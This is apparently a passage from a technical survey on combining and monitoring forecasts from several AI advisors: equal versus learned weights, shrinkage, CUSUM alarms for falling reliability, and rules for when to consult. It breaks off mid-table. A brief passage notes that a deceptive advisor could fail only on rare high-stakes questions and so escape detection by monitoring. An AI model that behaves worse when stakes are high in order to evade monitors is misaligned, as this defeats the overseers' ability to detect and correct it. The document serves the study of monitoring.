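Estimation error explains much of why equal weights can beat learned weights. Suppose two forecasters make independent errors with variances of 1.0 and 1.2. The optimal weight on the better forecaster is 1.2/2.2, or about 0.545, which gives a combined error variance of about 0.5455. A plain average has an error variance of (1.0 + 1.2)/4 = 0.55. Knowing both variances exactly would therefore reduce the error variance by only about 0.0045, or less than 1%.

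For any weight w, the combined error variance is

0.5455 + 2.2(w − 0.545)².

An overseer who estimates the two variances from n past errors of each forecaster will get w slightly wrong. If the errors are bell-shaped, the variance of the estimated weight is about 0.246/n. Multiplying by 2.2 gives an average increase in squared error of about 0.54/n. The estimated weights therefore beat equal weights only when 0.54/n is below 0.0045, which takes about 120 observations. With 20 observations, the estimated weight is typically off by 0.11, whereas a weight of 0.5 is off by only 0.045.

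The number of observations required depends heavily on how different the forecasters are.

| Error variances | Optimal weight on the better forecaster | Error with optimal weights | Error of the plain average | Observations before learning pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.524 | 0.524 | 0.525 | about 440 |
| 1.0 and 1.2 | 0.545 | 0.545 | 0.550 | about 120 |
| 1.0 and 1.5 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.625 | about 23 |
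| 1.0 and 2.0 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.750 | about 7 |

The formula is an approximation for long records, so the last row is rough. Small differences hardly matter and take hundreds of rounds to exploit, while large ones quickly become useful.

Unpredictable outcomes slow learning further. Chance in an event adds the same error to both forecasts of it, and no choice of weights can remove that error. If this shared error adds 1.0 to both variances, the optimal weight and its benefit stay the same, but the weight is harder to estimate. For an overseer who chooses the weight that would have minimised past squared error, estimation adds about 1.55/n to the expected squared error, where 1.55 is the error variance of the combined forecast and n is the number of past observations. Learned weights then need about 340 observations to beat equal weights on average.

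Drift can prevent learned weights from ever outperforming equal weights. With a forgetting factor of 0.95, even the longest record is equivalent to only 39 observations. That is enough when the advisors' variances are 1.0 and 1.5, but too few when they are 1.0 and 1.2. To reach the 120 observations needed in the second case, the forgetting factor must be at least about 0.983, which would make the overseer slower to notice a real decline.

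Optimal weights require more estimates as the number of advisors grows. Five advisors require five variances and ten covariances, while fifteen require 15 and 105. Qian and colleagues distinguish two goals. In *combining for adaptation*, the overseer tries to match the best single forecaster. In *combining for improvement*, it tries to match the best weighted average, which may beat every forecaster. With K forecasters and T outcomes, the unavoidable extra error is of the order of log(K)/T for the first goal and, if T is larger than K², K log(1 + T/K)/T for the second. Ignoring constants, 15 forecasters and 1,000 outcomes give 0.003 for the first goal and 0.063 for the second. Hedge's guarantee is relative to the best single advisor, so it addresses only the first goal. An overseer who uses Hedge when a mixture would be much better may do worse than the plain average even though the guarantee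 holds.

Estimated weights can also introduce bias. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, point out that the usual proof of optimality treats the weights as fixed, when in practice they are estimated from random data. With estimated weights, the combined forecast can be biased even if every forecaster is unbiased, and its variance is larger than with fixed weights. For example, suppose one forecaster is always exactly right, and the other is 1 too high half the time and 1 too low the other half. If the second forecaster's weight, estimated from recent results, happens to be 0.7 when it is too high and 0.3 when it is too low, the combined forecast is too high by 0.2 on average. Equal weights can't produce this bias because they never change. Claeskens and colleagues conclude that estimated "optimal" weights may do worse than equal weights, and may not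 even improve on the original forecasts.

### Why tests rarely settle the question

Most comparisons of equal and learned weights use too little data to show which is better. In *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) simulated two forecasting models whose optimal weights were far from equal, at 0.25 and 0.75. They used half of each data set to estimate the models and the weights, and the other half to test whether the estimated weights beat equal weights. With fewer than 1,000 observations, the standard test detected the advantage less than half the time.

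A difference between learned and equal weights is hard to detect, mainly because both combinations use the same forecasts, and chance variation in those forecasts easily hides the effect of the weights. In the example with variances of 1.0 and 1.2, even an overseer who knew the optimal weight would need roughly 3,800 outcomes for an 80% chance of showing, at the 5% significance level, that it beats equal weights. Learned weights would start to help after about 120 outcomes, but the overseer would have no convincing evidence of this until thousands of rounds later. A study that finds "no significant difference" between learned and equal weights is therefore weak evidence that equal weights are as good.

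Frazier and colleagues show that the problem disappears if the researcher estimates the forecasting models and the weights in one step. An overseer that buys advice from several providers can't do this, because it can't retrain their models.

Some of the average's reputation may also come from how researchers choose what to compare. Qian and colleagues note that researchers usually remove poor forecasters before the comparison, which leaves a group of similar quality that suits equal weights. Researchers may also be less inclined to report cases where the average does badly. An overseer that pools every available model without testing them shouldn't expect the average to do as well as it does in the economics literature.

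Qian and colleagues give an example in which the average fails. One forecaster uses the correct model, and the other ignores the relevant information and always predicts the long-run mean. If that information accounts for half of the variation in the outcome, the average's squared error is 25% higher than the first forecaster's, and a longer record doesn't shrink the gap. Qian and colleagues also found that adding a poor or redundant forecaster can substantially change the average's performance.

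### Evidence for weights that change

After a sudden change in the economy, which economists call a structural break, weights estimated from the whole history can do worse than equal weights. But if the break changes which forecaster is better and the new ranking lasts, weights that adapt can do better than both.

Ravazzolo, van Dijk and Verbeek (2007), in *Predictive gains from forecast combinations using time varying model weights*, compared eight ways of combining two forecasts. One method let the weights follow a random walk and estimated them with a Kalman filter. They repeated each simulation 1,000 times, with 240 observations for estimation and 120 for testing. Weights that changed over time gave the most accurate results when the two forecasts were weakly correlated and the process behind the data shifted. They also gave the best forecasts of S&P 500 returns and the highest profits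 after transaction costs. Both forecasting models were poor on their own, and which one was better changed over time. With only two forecasts, there were also few weights to estimate.

Chen and Maung (2020), in *Time-varying Forecast Combination for High-Dimensional Data*, let each weight change smoothly over time in whatever way fits the data. When there are many forecasters, their method reduces the weights of irrelevant ones to zero. It outperformed existing combination methods in simulations with structural change, and they report favourable results for inflation and stock returns. However, the extra error from estimation shrinks more slowly than it does with constant weights, in proportion to 1/T^0.8 rather than 1/T for T observations. Ignoring constants, that makes it about four times as large at 1,000 observations.

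Gary Koop and Dimitris Korobilis reported in 2012 that dynamic model averaging, which lets old evidence about the weights fade, forecast American inflation substantially better than simple regressions and than single models whose coefficients could change. This result alone doesn't show that the method beats the plain average, which often beats single models too.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub combined short-term forecasts of cases and deaths from many research teams. Evan Ray and colleagues compared trained ensembles, which weighted the teams by past performance, with untrained ones, which did not. The teams' relative accuracy was unstable, and some forecasts were occasionally out of line with the reported data. In these conditions, they recommended the equally weighted median of all the teams' forecasts. Trained ensembles could also help when some teams had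 a stable record of good performance.

The median is a useful alternative to the average because one absurd forecast can move the average a long way but has little effect on the median. Otherwise, Wang and colleagues found little agreement in the literature about which is more accurate.

### Combining forecasts from language models

Two studies from 2026 find that learned weights usually beat the plain average of language models' forecasts. However, some of the improvement comes from correcting errors that the models share, and neither study shows how well the weights perform under continuing drift.

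In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) used forecasts from 70 language models on ForecastBench, an ongoing test with questions about future events. They divided the models into 16 overlapping groups that had answered the same questions. Within each group, they formed every possible pair after excluding the best model and any tied with it, for a total of 1,121 pairs. They learned two weights for each pair from about half of the group's questions (at least 500). On the other half, the learned combination had a lower Brier score than the plain average for 949 pairs (85%). It matched or beat the group's best single model for 28% of the pairs, compared with 6% for the average.

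The weights did not have to add up to one, so the method could also lower every forecast. In one group of older models, the best pair was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large, with weights of 0.45 and 0.23. If both models gave an event a probability of 0.8, the combined forecast would be about 0.55. This corrects a shared tendency to overestimate how often the answer is yes, which is separate from deciding which model to trust more. In several groups of newer models, the best pair's weights were close to equal and added up to about one, so the combined forecast was almost a plain average. For example, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had weights of 0.53 and 0.49.

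Peng and colleagues checked whether correcting each model separately would do as well as combining models. The best corrected model matched the best pair in only two of the 16 groups, so combining models does add something. Correcting the plain average in the same way would test more directly whether unequal weights help. They also split the questions into training and test halves at random, so both halves came from the same period. They therefore did not test the weights on later questions, where an overseer's weights must work.

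In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) tested weights on later questions. He asked 15 language models for the probability of statements based on prediction-market questions. He trained two methods of combining their answers on 160 questions settled before September 2025 and tested them on 94 settled later, after every model's training data ended.

| Method | Brier score on the 94 later questions |
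|---|---|
| Logistic regression (learned weights) | 0.241 |
| Always answering 0.5 | 0.250 |
| Small neural network | 0.264 |
| Plain average | 0.313 |
| Median | 0.343 |

The learned weights beat the plain average by 0.072, but always answering 0.5 and ignoring the models would have beaten it by 0.063. The models were far too confident, so most of the improvement could have come from moving their forecasts towards the middle. The weights also extracted some information. The logistic regression gave a true statement a higher probability than a false one 63% of the time, compared with 50% for the plain average, which is no better than chance. But the regression came closer to the truth than the average on only 46 of the 94 questions.

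The learned weights had almost no relation to the models' individual accuracy. Douven found that the regression gave larger weights, positive or negative, to models whose errors were less correlated with the others'. Nine of the 15 weights were negative, so a high probability from one of those models lowered the combined forecast. Negative weights can be correct in theory. Suppose the two forecasters with variances of 1.0 and 1.2 had errors with a correlation of 0.95. The optimal weights would then be 1.34 and −0.34, because the difference between the forecasts would help predict the better forecaster's error. But this works only while both advisors keep making the same mistakes, and an update to either model can end that pattern.

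Averaging also helps within a single system. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that makes several independent forecasts for each question and averages them. The average was far more accurate than a single forecast. The median and an average without the highest and lowest forecasts did about equally well. If the forecasts come from repeated runs of the same model with the same information, their expected errors are equal, so learning separate weights would not help.

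Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Tomorrow Becomes Today*, tested weights that keep changing during use. In their program, a language model chooses among numerical forecasting models and corrects their forecasts. After each outcome, the program updates the forecasting models' weights, how it selects among the language model's proposals, and the size of the corrections. In all eight subject areas tested, it was more accurate than a version with fixed settings. Since the program updated all three together, this comparison doesn't show how much the weights contributed, or whether they would beat a plain average.

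### Shrinking towards equal weights

An overseer doesn't have to choose between learned and equal weights. It can use

weight = (1 − s) × equal weight + s × learned weight,

and increase s as outcomes accumulate. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*. In the example with two forecasters, the combined error is lowest when

s = n / (n + n₀),

where n is the number of observations and n₀ is the number needed before learned weights beat the average, about 120 for variances of 1.0 and 1.2. The table shows how much each method's error exceeds the error with the optimal weights.

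| Observations | Equal weights | Learned weights | Shrunk weights | Share s given to the learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0045 | 0.0270 | 0.0039 | 0.14 |
| 120 | 0.0045 | 0.0045 | 0.0023 | 0.50 |
| 500 | 0.0045 | 0.0011 | 0.0009 | 0.81 |

With the right n₀, shrunk weights are better than both alternatives at every length of record. The overseer can only estimate n₀, but the earlier table gives a reasonable guess. n₀ should be about 120 if the overseer expects error variances to differ by 20%, and about 23 if it expects them to differ by 50%. With more than two advisors, n₀ should usually be larger because there are more weights to estimate.

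An overseer who discounts old results should use the equivalent number of observations in place of n. With a forgetting factor of 0.95, that number is 39, so the learned weights get a share of about a quarter if n₀ is 120 and about 63% if n₀ is 23. Neither share rises further, because drift limits how many past results are useful. Hu and colleagues use a formula of the same form to phase in what their program learns from outcomes.

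Shrinkage can also be built into the calculation of the weights. Thompson and colleagues describe adding the same positive number to every forecaster's estimated error variance before computing the optimal weights. The larger the number, the closer the weights are to equal. In the example with a correlation of 0.95, adding 0.1 changes the weights from 1.34 and −0.34 to 0.81 and 0.19, and adding 1 changes them to 0.55 and 0.45. Zou, Vasnev and colleagues explain in *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025) that requiring the weights to be non-negative and add up to one has a similar effect. It is equivalent to reducing some of the estimated variances and covariances. An overseer who expects the advisors to change should probably keep this restriction, since it rules out negative weights, which rely on one advisor continuing to repeat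 another's mistakes.

When the overseer asks about several subjects, it can also shrink the weights for each subject towards their average across subjects. Thompson and colleagues tested this on the European Central Bank's survey, where the subjects were different economic variables and forecasting horizons. Forecasts were usually most accurate when the weights were a compromise between a separate set for each subject and a single set for all. This helps an overseer that has many verified outcomes in one subject and few in another, as long as the advisors' strengths carry over between the two.

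Learned weights can be shrunk toward a target other than equal weights. *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (Su, Guo and Zhang, 2026) starts from weights based on past performance, then reduces the weight of any forecast that is far from the others on the current question. The method beat the alternatives it was tested against on Walmart sales and on a survey of American economic forecasters. It performed consistently well when past performance and current agreement had similar influence. A forecaster who disagrees with the rest may be the only one with important information, which is why the method also takes past performance into account.

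### Entering the average as one more advisor

The overseer can also treat the plain average as an extra advisor and let Hedge or fixed share set its weight. Qian and colleagues propose this with AFTER, which, like Hedge, reweights forecasts exponentially by past performance. They combine the individual forecasts in several ways and enter the results as candidates alongside the plain average. Over time, the weight shifts to the average if it is best, or to one forecaster or a more elaborate combination if that is clearly better. In their simulations and in tests on a survey of American forecasters, this largely solved the puzzle of equal weights beating learned ones.

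Adding the average can increase the overseer's loss only slightly. Suppose the overseer uses Hedge with the logarithmic score and a learning rate of 1, and starts with a weight of ½ on the average and ¼ on each of A and B. However long the run lasts, the overseer's total loss can exceed the average's by at most ln 2, or 0.69, and either advisor's by at most ln 4, or 1.39.

Fixed share gives weaker limits but can follow a change. With the same starting weights and a share rate of 0.005, its total loss over 200 rounds exceeds the average's by at most 1.7. It exceeds that of a perfectly timed switch from A to B by at most 8.8, compared with 7.7 when A and B are the only candidates. The overseer thus accepts a slightly weaker guarantee about switching in return for the assurance that it will never do much worse than the plain average. (If the overseer picks one advisor at random for right-or-wrong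 answers, it can enter a majority vote instead, provided there are at least three advisors.)

An overseer with a new group of advisors should therefore remove any advisor that is much worse than the rest, then start with the plain average of the others. If K advisors have independent errors of equal variance, adding another improves the average only if its error variance is less than (2 + 1/K) times theirs. The limit is 3 times for a second advisor and 2.25 times for a fifth. It is lower if the errors are positively correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the limit for a second advisor is about 1.7 times.

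If the average is consistently overconfident or biased toward yes, the overseer should correct that next. The correction requires estimating only one or two numbers, so it needs far fewer outcomes than learning a weight for every advisor. Unequal weights are worth adding when the advisors' error variances differ by about half or more and the differences last for at least several dozen scored rounds. Differences of a fifth need to last for more than a hundred rounds. If providers change their models more often than that, the overseer should keep the weights close to equal unless one advisor's errors become much larger than the others'.

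## Noticing a sudden fall in reliability

An overseer that keeps its weights close to equal still needs to notice when one advisor becomes much worse. Learned weights react to a fall in reliability, but making them react faster also makes the estimates noisier. An alarm for sudden falls lets the overseer use a long history of results while reliability seems stable, and drop old evidence only when recent results contradict it. The alarm also prompts the overseer to investigate the cause.

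Hospitals face the same problem when they monitor surgeons. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, warn that adding up results over time can delay detection of a decline. They recommend a cumulative-sum test and suggest running it in the background if staff prefer a different chart.

### The cumulative-sum test

E. S. Page introduced the cumulative-sum test, or *CUSUM*, in 1954. The overseer chooses the advisor's normal accuracy and a lower accuracy that it wants to notice. It then keeps a score that starts at zero. After each verified outcome, it

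1. adds ln(new error rate / old error rate) if the advisor was wrong;
2. adds ln(new accuracy / old accuracy), which is negative, if the advisor was right;
3. sets the score back to zero if it has fallen below zero;
4. raises an alarm if the score has reached a threshold h.

For a fall in reliability from 90% to 60%, each mistake adds ln(0.4/0.1) = 1.39 to the score and each right answer subtracts 0.41. The table shows a short run with an alarm threshold of 4.8, which gives about one false alarm per 1,000 rounds.

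| Round | A's answer | Step | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | −0.41 | 0 |
| 2 | wrong | +1.39 | 1.39 |
| 3 | right | −0.41 | 0.98 |
| 4 | right | −0.41 | 0.57 |
| 5 | right | −0.41 | 0.16 |
| 6 | right | −0.41 | 0 |
| 7 | wrong | +1.39 | 1.39 |
| 8 | wrong | +1.39 | 2.78 |
| 9 | right | −0.41 | 2.37 |
| 10 | wrong | +1.39 | 3.76 |
| 11 | wrong | +1.39 | 5.15, alarm |

Four right answers cancel the first mistake, but four mistakes in the next five rounds set off the alarm. Because the score can't go below zero, a long good record doesn't earn A credit that would delay the alarm. The round where the score was last zero also shows when the change probably began. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) explains that the score always uses the most likely starting point for the change, which here is just after round 6.

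To set the threshold, the overseer can simulate many runs with no change in reliability, record the highest score in each, and choose a value that only an acceptable share of those scores exceed, as *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* suggests. Scores based on right-or-wrong answers move in fixed steps, so the overseer usually can't match a target false-alarm rate exactly, as *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) notes.

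A wrong estimate of normal accuracy matters more. If A's normal accuracy were actually 85%, the test above would raise a false alarm roughly every 200 rounds instead of every 1,000.

### How quickly a test can notice

The speed of detection depends on how much the new outcomes differ from the old ones. The usual measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. For each possible outcome, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average these logarithms using the new probabilities. If the error rate rises from e₀ to e₁, the divergence is

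D = e₁ ln(e₁/e₀) + (1 − e₁) ln((1 − e₁)/(1 − e₀)).

This is also the average CUSUM step after the change. If the overseer tolerates one false alarm every γ (gamma) rounds on average, the shortest possible delay is approximately

ln γ / D.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula in terms of evidence. Each round after the change supplies D units of evidence on average, and the overseer needs ln γ units before it can stop. Gary Lorden and Tze Leung Lai proved that no test can have a shorter delay than this in the limit of very rare false alarms, and CUSUM achieves it.

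| Fall in accuracy | Divergence D | ln 1,000 / D | CUSUM tuned to one false alarm per 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 60% | 0.311 | about 22 rounds | about 15 rounds |
| 90% to 85% | 0.0122 | about 560 rounds | about 140 rounds |

The last column uses more accurate approximations from Pepelyshev and Polunchenko's *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015). They point out that a threshold of ln γ always keeps false alarms at least γ rounds apart on average. But this threshold is stricter than necessary. At ln 1,000 (6.9), the test for a fall to 60% raises a false alarm only about once in 8,700 rounds, and the test for a fall to 85% about once in 100,000. The simple formula is therefore too pessimistic at this scale, especially for small falls, but a small fall still takes about nine times as long to notice as a large one.

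Since the overseer doesn't know how far an advisor's reliability will fall, designing the test for a small fall is safer. At one false alarm per 1,000 rounds, a test designed for a fall to 85% detects a fall to 60% after about 20 rounds, only five more than a test designed for that larger fall. Measuring the wrong thing does more harm than designing for the wrong size of fall. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) warns that a monitor may have almost no power if its measure doesn't match the change. For instance, an overseer that tracks only answer length could miss a complete collapse in accuracy.

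For rare, high-stakes questions, even the best test is too slow. If such questions arrive once a week, noticing a fall from 90% to 60% takes more than three months, and A is expected to get six of them wrong in that time. Noticing a fall to 85% takes nearly three years. The overseer therefore needs more evidence than these outcomes provide, for example from regularly asking A similar questions with known answers. Everyday questions help only if the same failure shows up in them, and a deceptive advisor could fail only when the stakes are high.

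More detailed measurements also shorten the delay. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* looks for the point in an answer where a language model starts making things up. It takes 33 measurements at each token (a word or part of one) and estimates that a token gives about 3.5 units of evidence, compared with 0.31 for a right-or-wrong score after A's fall to 60%.

### Has the ranking changed?

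CUSUM compares an advisor with its own past, but the weights depend on how the advisors compare with one another. Giacomini and Rossi (2007), in *Model Selection and Forecast Comparison in Unstable Environments*, developed a *fluctuation test* for comparing two advisors over time. The overseer takes the difference between the advisors' losses in each round, sums these differences over a moving window of m rounds, and divides by σ√m, where σ measures how much the differences vary. The overseer then plots the result with an upper and a lower boundary. If the two advisors were equally good at every moment, the line would rarely cross either boundary.

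The method can show a reversal that is not visible in the overall average. In the running example, A and B are level over the full 200 rounds, but with a window of 100 rounds, the statistic is expected to be about 2.5 in A's favour before the fall and 2.5 in B's favour afterwards. The test could still easily miss the change. An ordinary 5% test of one window has a limit of 1.96, and the fluctuation test needs higher boundaries because it checks many windows, which gives the statistic more chances to cross them.

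Giacomini and Rossi used the method to compare an economic model of Europe with a standard statistical one, and found that the economic model's relative performance improved during the 1990s. They also describe a test for a single reversal that estimates when it happened, and a sequential test for monitoring relative performance in real time. Martins and Perron (2015), in *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities*, suggest instead applying standard tests for structural breaks to the average loss difference.

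### Monitoring with few verified outcomes

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the need for verified outcomes by having a second model supply provisional answers. In each round of testing, the monitor received one question with a verified answer and 15 without. It scored the deployed model on those 15 using the second model's answers, then used verified answers to correct the bias from that model's errors. The corrected estimate is right on average even if the second model is poor, but a better one makes it more precise.

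The monitor raises an alarm when there is enough statistical evidence that the average error since deployment exceeds the original error by more than a set tolerance. The method caps the probability of ever raising a false alarm, at 25% in most tests.

In one test, the deployed model, a small Qwen model, answered exam-style questions that became harder from round 200. Its average error passed the limit at round 280. The monitor, which also used a second model, raised the alarm at about round 500, compared with 530 for a method that used only the verified answers. With GPT-4.1 as the second model, the alarm came at about round 450, still about 170 rounds after the error passed the limit.

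Averaging since deployment also has the same problem as the lifetime record. If A had been 90% accurate for 1,000 rounds before falling to 60%, its average error would take another 200 rounds to exceed a tolerance of 5 percentage points, even with perfect information. CUSUM avoids this delay by resetting its score to zero whenever it would fall below zero.

### Has the advisor changed, or have the questions?

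The questions in this test had become harder while the Qwen model stayed the same, so replacing it with another advisor might not have helped.

The overseer can start by checking whether the other advisors also got worse. If A and B both lose 15 points, the questions probably got harder, but if only A gets worse, the problem is probably with A. This comparison can mislead because hard questions may hurt some advisors more than others, and an update to a shared model can make several advisors worse at once.

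A risk-adjusted CUSUM allows for the difficulty of each question. Surgical monitoring uses it because some patients are much more likely to die than others. *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* gives the step as

−ln(1 − π + Qπ), plus ln Q if the outcome was bad,

where π is the normal probability of a bad outcome in that case and Q is the increase in the odds that the test looks for. For an advisor, π is its usual error rate on that type of question. A's fall from 90% to 60% multiplies the odds of a mistake by six, so Q = 6. A mistake then adds 1.70 on an easy question with a normal error rate of 2%, but only 0.54 on a hard one with a rate of 50%. A right answer subtracts 0.10 and 1.25 respectively. More hard questions therefore don't push the score up, provided that the overseer's estimates of π are correct.

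*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) runs two monitors. One tracks only the inputs, and the other tracks the model's errors after adjusting for any change in the inputs. An alarm from the input monitor alone suggests a harmless change in the questions. If both raise an alarm, the questions have probably changed too much for the adjustment to work. If only the error monitor raises an alarm, the relation between questions and correct answers has probably changed.

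On medical spending data with a harmless change in the inputs, this method avoided the unnecessary alarms that a standard monitor raised. On three data sets with harmful changes, it raised an alarm after 116, 190 and 173 rounds on average, while an earlier method with the same 1% limit on false alarms took 537, 603 and 803. The deployed model stayed fixed in these experiments. If an advisor changes instead, its errors also change while the questions stay the same, so the two monitors can't distinguish a changed advisor from a changed world.

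The overseer can separate these cases by asking the advisor the same stored questions again. If the correct answers haven't changed, a lasting drop in the score must come from the advisor. Chauvin and colleagues used a cheap version of this check, sending one-letter prompts every hour. At GPT-4.1's prices, this costs about $0.14 a year per model, compared with $332 for hourly tests on 100 algebra questions. But it needs the model's word probabilities, which only 23% of the working services on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned on request. It can also miss changes that don't affect the first word.

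A detected change is only a reason to test the advisor's accuracy. Rossi points out that in economic forecasting, a change in a model's parameters is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in its accuracy.

### What to do after an alarm

The right response to an alarm depends on how likely it is to be true. Suppose an overseer asks each of five advisors ten questions a day and runs a separate test on each advisor. If each test gives one false alarm per 1,000 rounds, the overseer gets about 18 false alarms a year. At Chauvin and colleagues' rate of about four model changes a year for five advisors, only about one alarm in five would be true, even if every change caused a large fall in accuracy. Raising the threshold from 4.8 to 6.9 cuts the false alarms to about two a year, but detecting A's fall then takes about 22 rounds instead of 15. This is usually a good trade.

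The table shows the loss from each response if A is still 90% accurate. It assumes that A had a weight of 0.8 and B had 0.2, and that the overseer picks one of them at random in each round.

| Response | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|
| Halve A's weight for 50 rounds | 3 extra mistakes |
| Reset A's record | after 20 new results, the margin of error is ±13 points, compared with ±6 for the old 100-round record |
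| Suspend A for 50 rounds | 6 extra mistakes |
| Test A on 20 known questions | the price of 20 answers, and a 4% chance that A fails |
| Suspend A until it passes a 30-round readmission test | about 4 extra mistakes |

If A has fallen to 60%, suspending it for 50 rounds prevents 6 mistakes. Suspending it on a false alarm would add the same number, so immediate suspension is worthwhile only if the alarm is more likely true than false. When only one alarm in five is true, the overseer should test A before suspending it.

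A test of 20 questions with a pass mark of 16 works well for detecting a large fall in accuracy. An advisor with 90% accuracy fails it about 4% of the time, and one with 60% accuracy passes about 5% of the time. Telling 90% from 85% with similar error rates takes about 470 questions. The questions should resemble those the overseer now asks, and their answers shouldn't be public, because the advisor may have learned them in training.

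If the overseer resets A's record, the new record should include only results after the alarm. In the short run above, A got only one of the last five answers right, but those rounds set off the alarm because they were so bad. Counting them would make A look much worse than it is, even if its reliability had really fallen to 60%. Resetting is riskier with partial feedback, because the overseer may never return to A.

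To decide when to readmit an advisor, the overseer can run CUSUM in reverse, adding 0.41 for a right answer and subtracting 1.39 for a mistake. Surgical charts similarly keep one score for deterioration and another for improvement, as *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes. If the overseer readmits an advisor when its score reaches 6.9, one that is back at 90% is readmitted after about 30 scored rounds, while one still at 60% passes by luck less than once in 1,000 rounds on average. A suspended advisor must keep answering so that the overseer can score it. The overseer can score those answers without using them if it gets full feedback, but with partial feedback it needs questions with known answers. Once the advisor passes, the overseer can restore its weight gradually, which limits the damage if the advisor misuses its regained trust.

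## Deciding when to rely on no advisor

Suspending one advisor passes its weight to the others, which may be no better. The weights sum to one, so they compare the advisors with each other without showing whether any is worth following. Suppose one advisor has made 5 mistakes in 100 yes-or-no questions and another has made 10. With a learning rate of 0.5, Hedge gives them weights of 0.92 and 0.08. If they had made 60 and 65 mistakes, the weights would be the same, although both advisors would be less accurate than a coin toss.

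To decide whether to use any advice, the overseer must compare it with its own answer or with a fallback, such as a fixed forecast or a person who takes over the question. If a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and handing the question to a person counts as a loss of 0.3, an advisor is worth following only if it is right more than 70% of the time.

### Scoring the overseer's own answers

The simplest method is to include the overseer's own forecast as one more advisor. This limits how much the overseer can lose by following the others, just as including the plain average did. The overseer has to record its forecast before reading any advice, because a forecast made afterwards wouldn't show how well the overseer does alone.

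This method ignores the price of advice. It also treats all questions alike, even though the overseer may need help with law but not with arithmetic.

An overseer that compares estimated accuracies directly should also be careful about using the highest estimate among the advisors, because it tends to be too high. Suppose six advisors are each right 75% of the time and err independently. With a forgetting factor of 0.95, each estimate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and the highest of the six averages about 84%. An overseer that is right 80% of the time would then often consult when it would do better alone. It can avoid this by tracking how often it is right after consulting and comparing that with how often it is right alone.

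### BaRe-Mem's threshold for consulting

Feng, Huang and Poria (2026), in *BaRe-Mem*, describe a method that makes this comparison for each question. The overseer is a language model that can answer alone or read the answers of six other models. The decision depends on four numbers:

- κ (kappa) is the chance that the overseer is right on this question without help.
- T is the highest estimated reliability among the advisors' answers.
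- ρ (rho) is the overseer's accuracy after consulting when it has good advice.
- δ (delta) is how much accuracy the overseer loses by consulting when the advice is bad.

The expected accuracy after consulting is

A = Tρ + (1 − T)(κ − δ).

The overseer should consult if A is at least κ. Subtracting κ from both sides turns this into

T(ρ − κ) − (1 − T)δ ≥ 0,

where the first term is the expected gain from good advice and the second is the expected loss from bad advice. If δ is positive and ρ is greater than κ, the overseer should consult when

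T ≥ δ / (ρ + δ − κ).

Suppose the overseer is right 65% of the time alone and 85% of the time with good advice, and bad advice lowers its accuracy by 15 points. The threshold is then 0.15/0.35, or about 0.43. At T = 0.6, consulting gives an expected accuracy of 71%, so the overseer should consult. At T = 0.3, consulting gives 60.5%, so it should answer alone. The threshold rises with the overseer's own accuracy. If the overseer were right 75% of the time alone, with the same 85% accuracy under good advice and the same 15-point loss under bad advice, the threshold would be 0.60. An overseer that is right more than 85% of the time alone should never consult.

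BaRe-Mem doesn't include a consultation fee, but one is easy to add. If the fee is a fraction c of the value of a correct answer, the threshold becomes (δ + c)/(ρ + δ − κ). In the first example, a fee of 0.05 raises the threshold from 0.43 to 0.57. A fee of 0.20 raises it to 1, because the fee equals the gain from good advice.

### Estimating the numbers from verified outcomes

BaRe-Mem turns each answer into a vector x, using the overseer model's internal representation of the question and the answer. One part of x combines the advisor's identity with the question, so the method can rate the same advisor as reliable on one subject and unreliable on another. Another part describes the answer's content. The method also turns the overseer's own answer into a vector, which it uses to estimate κ.

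Once the outcome is known, each answer gets a score s of 1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong. A Bayesian linear regression predicts s from x. It keeps a vector of coefficients m and a matrix P that measures their uncertainty, and after each verified answer it computes

g = Px / (1 + xᵀPx),

new m = m + g(s − xᵀm),

new P = P − g(Px)ᵀ.

The Kalman gain g plays the same role as in the filter for gradual drift. The estimated reliability is Φ(xᵀm / √(1 + xᵀPx)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

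In a simple case, x is the number 1 and P starts at 1. The estimate starts at 0.50, rises to 0.66 and then 0.72 after two right answers, and falls to 0.59 after a mistake. The gains for these three results are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4.

The estimates stay too close to the middle. In this simple case, an advisor that is always wrong ends up at 0.16 instead of 0. Feng and colleagues saw the same problem in their tests, where estimates for advisors that were almost always wrong settled around 0.2. They point out that the decision only requires ranking consulting and answering alone correctly. A mistaken choice lowers accuracy by the difference between the two options, so errors matter little when that difference is small.

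A second regression estimates ρ and δ from questions on which the overseer consulted and later learned whether its final answer was right.

The method also uses the reliability estimates to scale the overseer model's attention to each advisor's text. The scaling factor is the ratio of the advisor's estimate to the highest estimate, raised to a power. Six advisors all rated 0.2 therefore get as much attention as six all rated 0.9, and only the consultation rule treats the two cases differently.

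### Tests with misleading advice

Feng and colleagues replaced a fixed share of the advisors' answers with fluent but wrong ones on nine benchmarks. They classed six of these as harder because the models' abilities varied more on them. The table shows the results on those six with Qwen3-14B as the overseer.

| Share of advice made misleading | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
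| Overseer alone | 66.5% | 66.5% | 66.5% | 66.5% | 66.5% |
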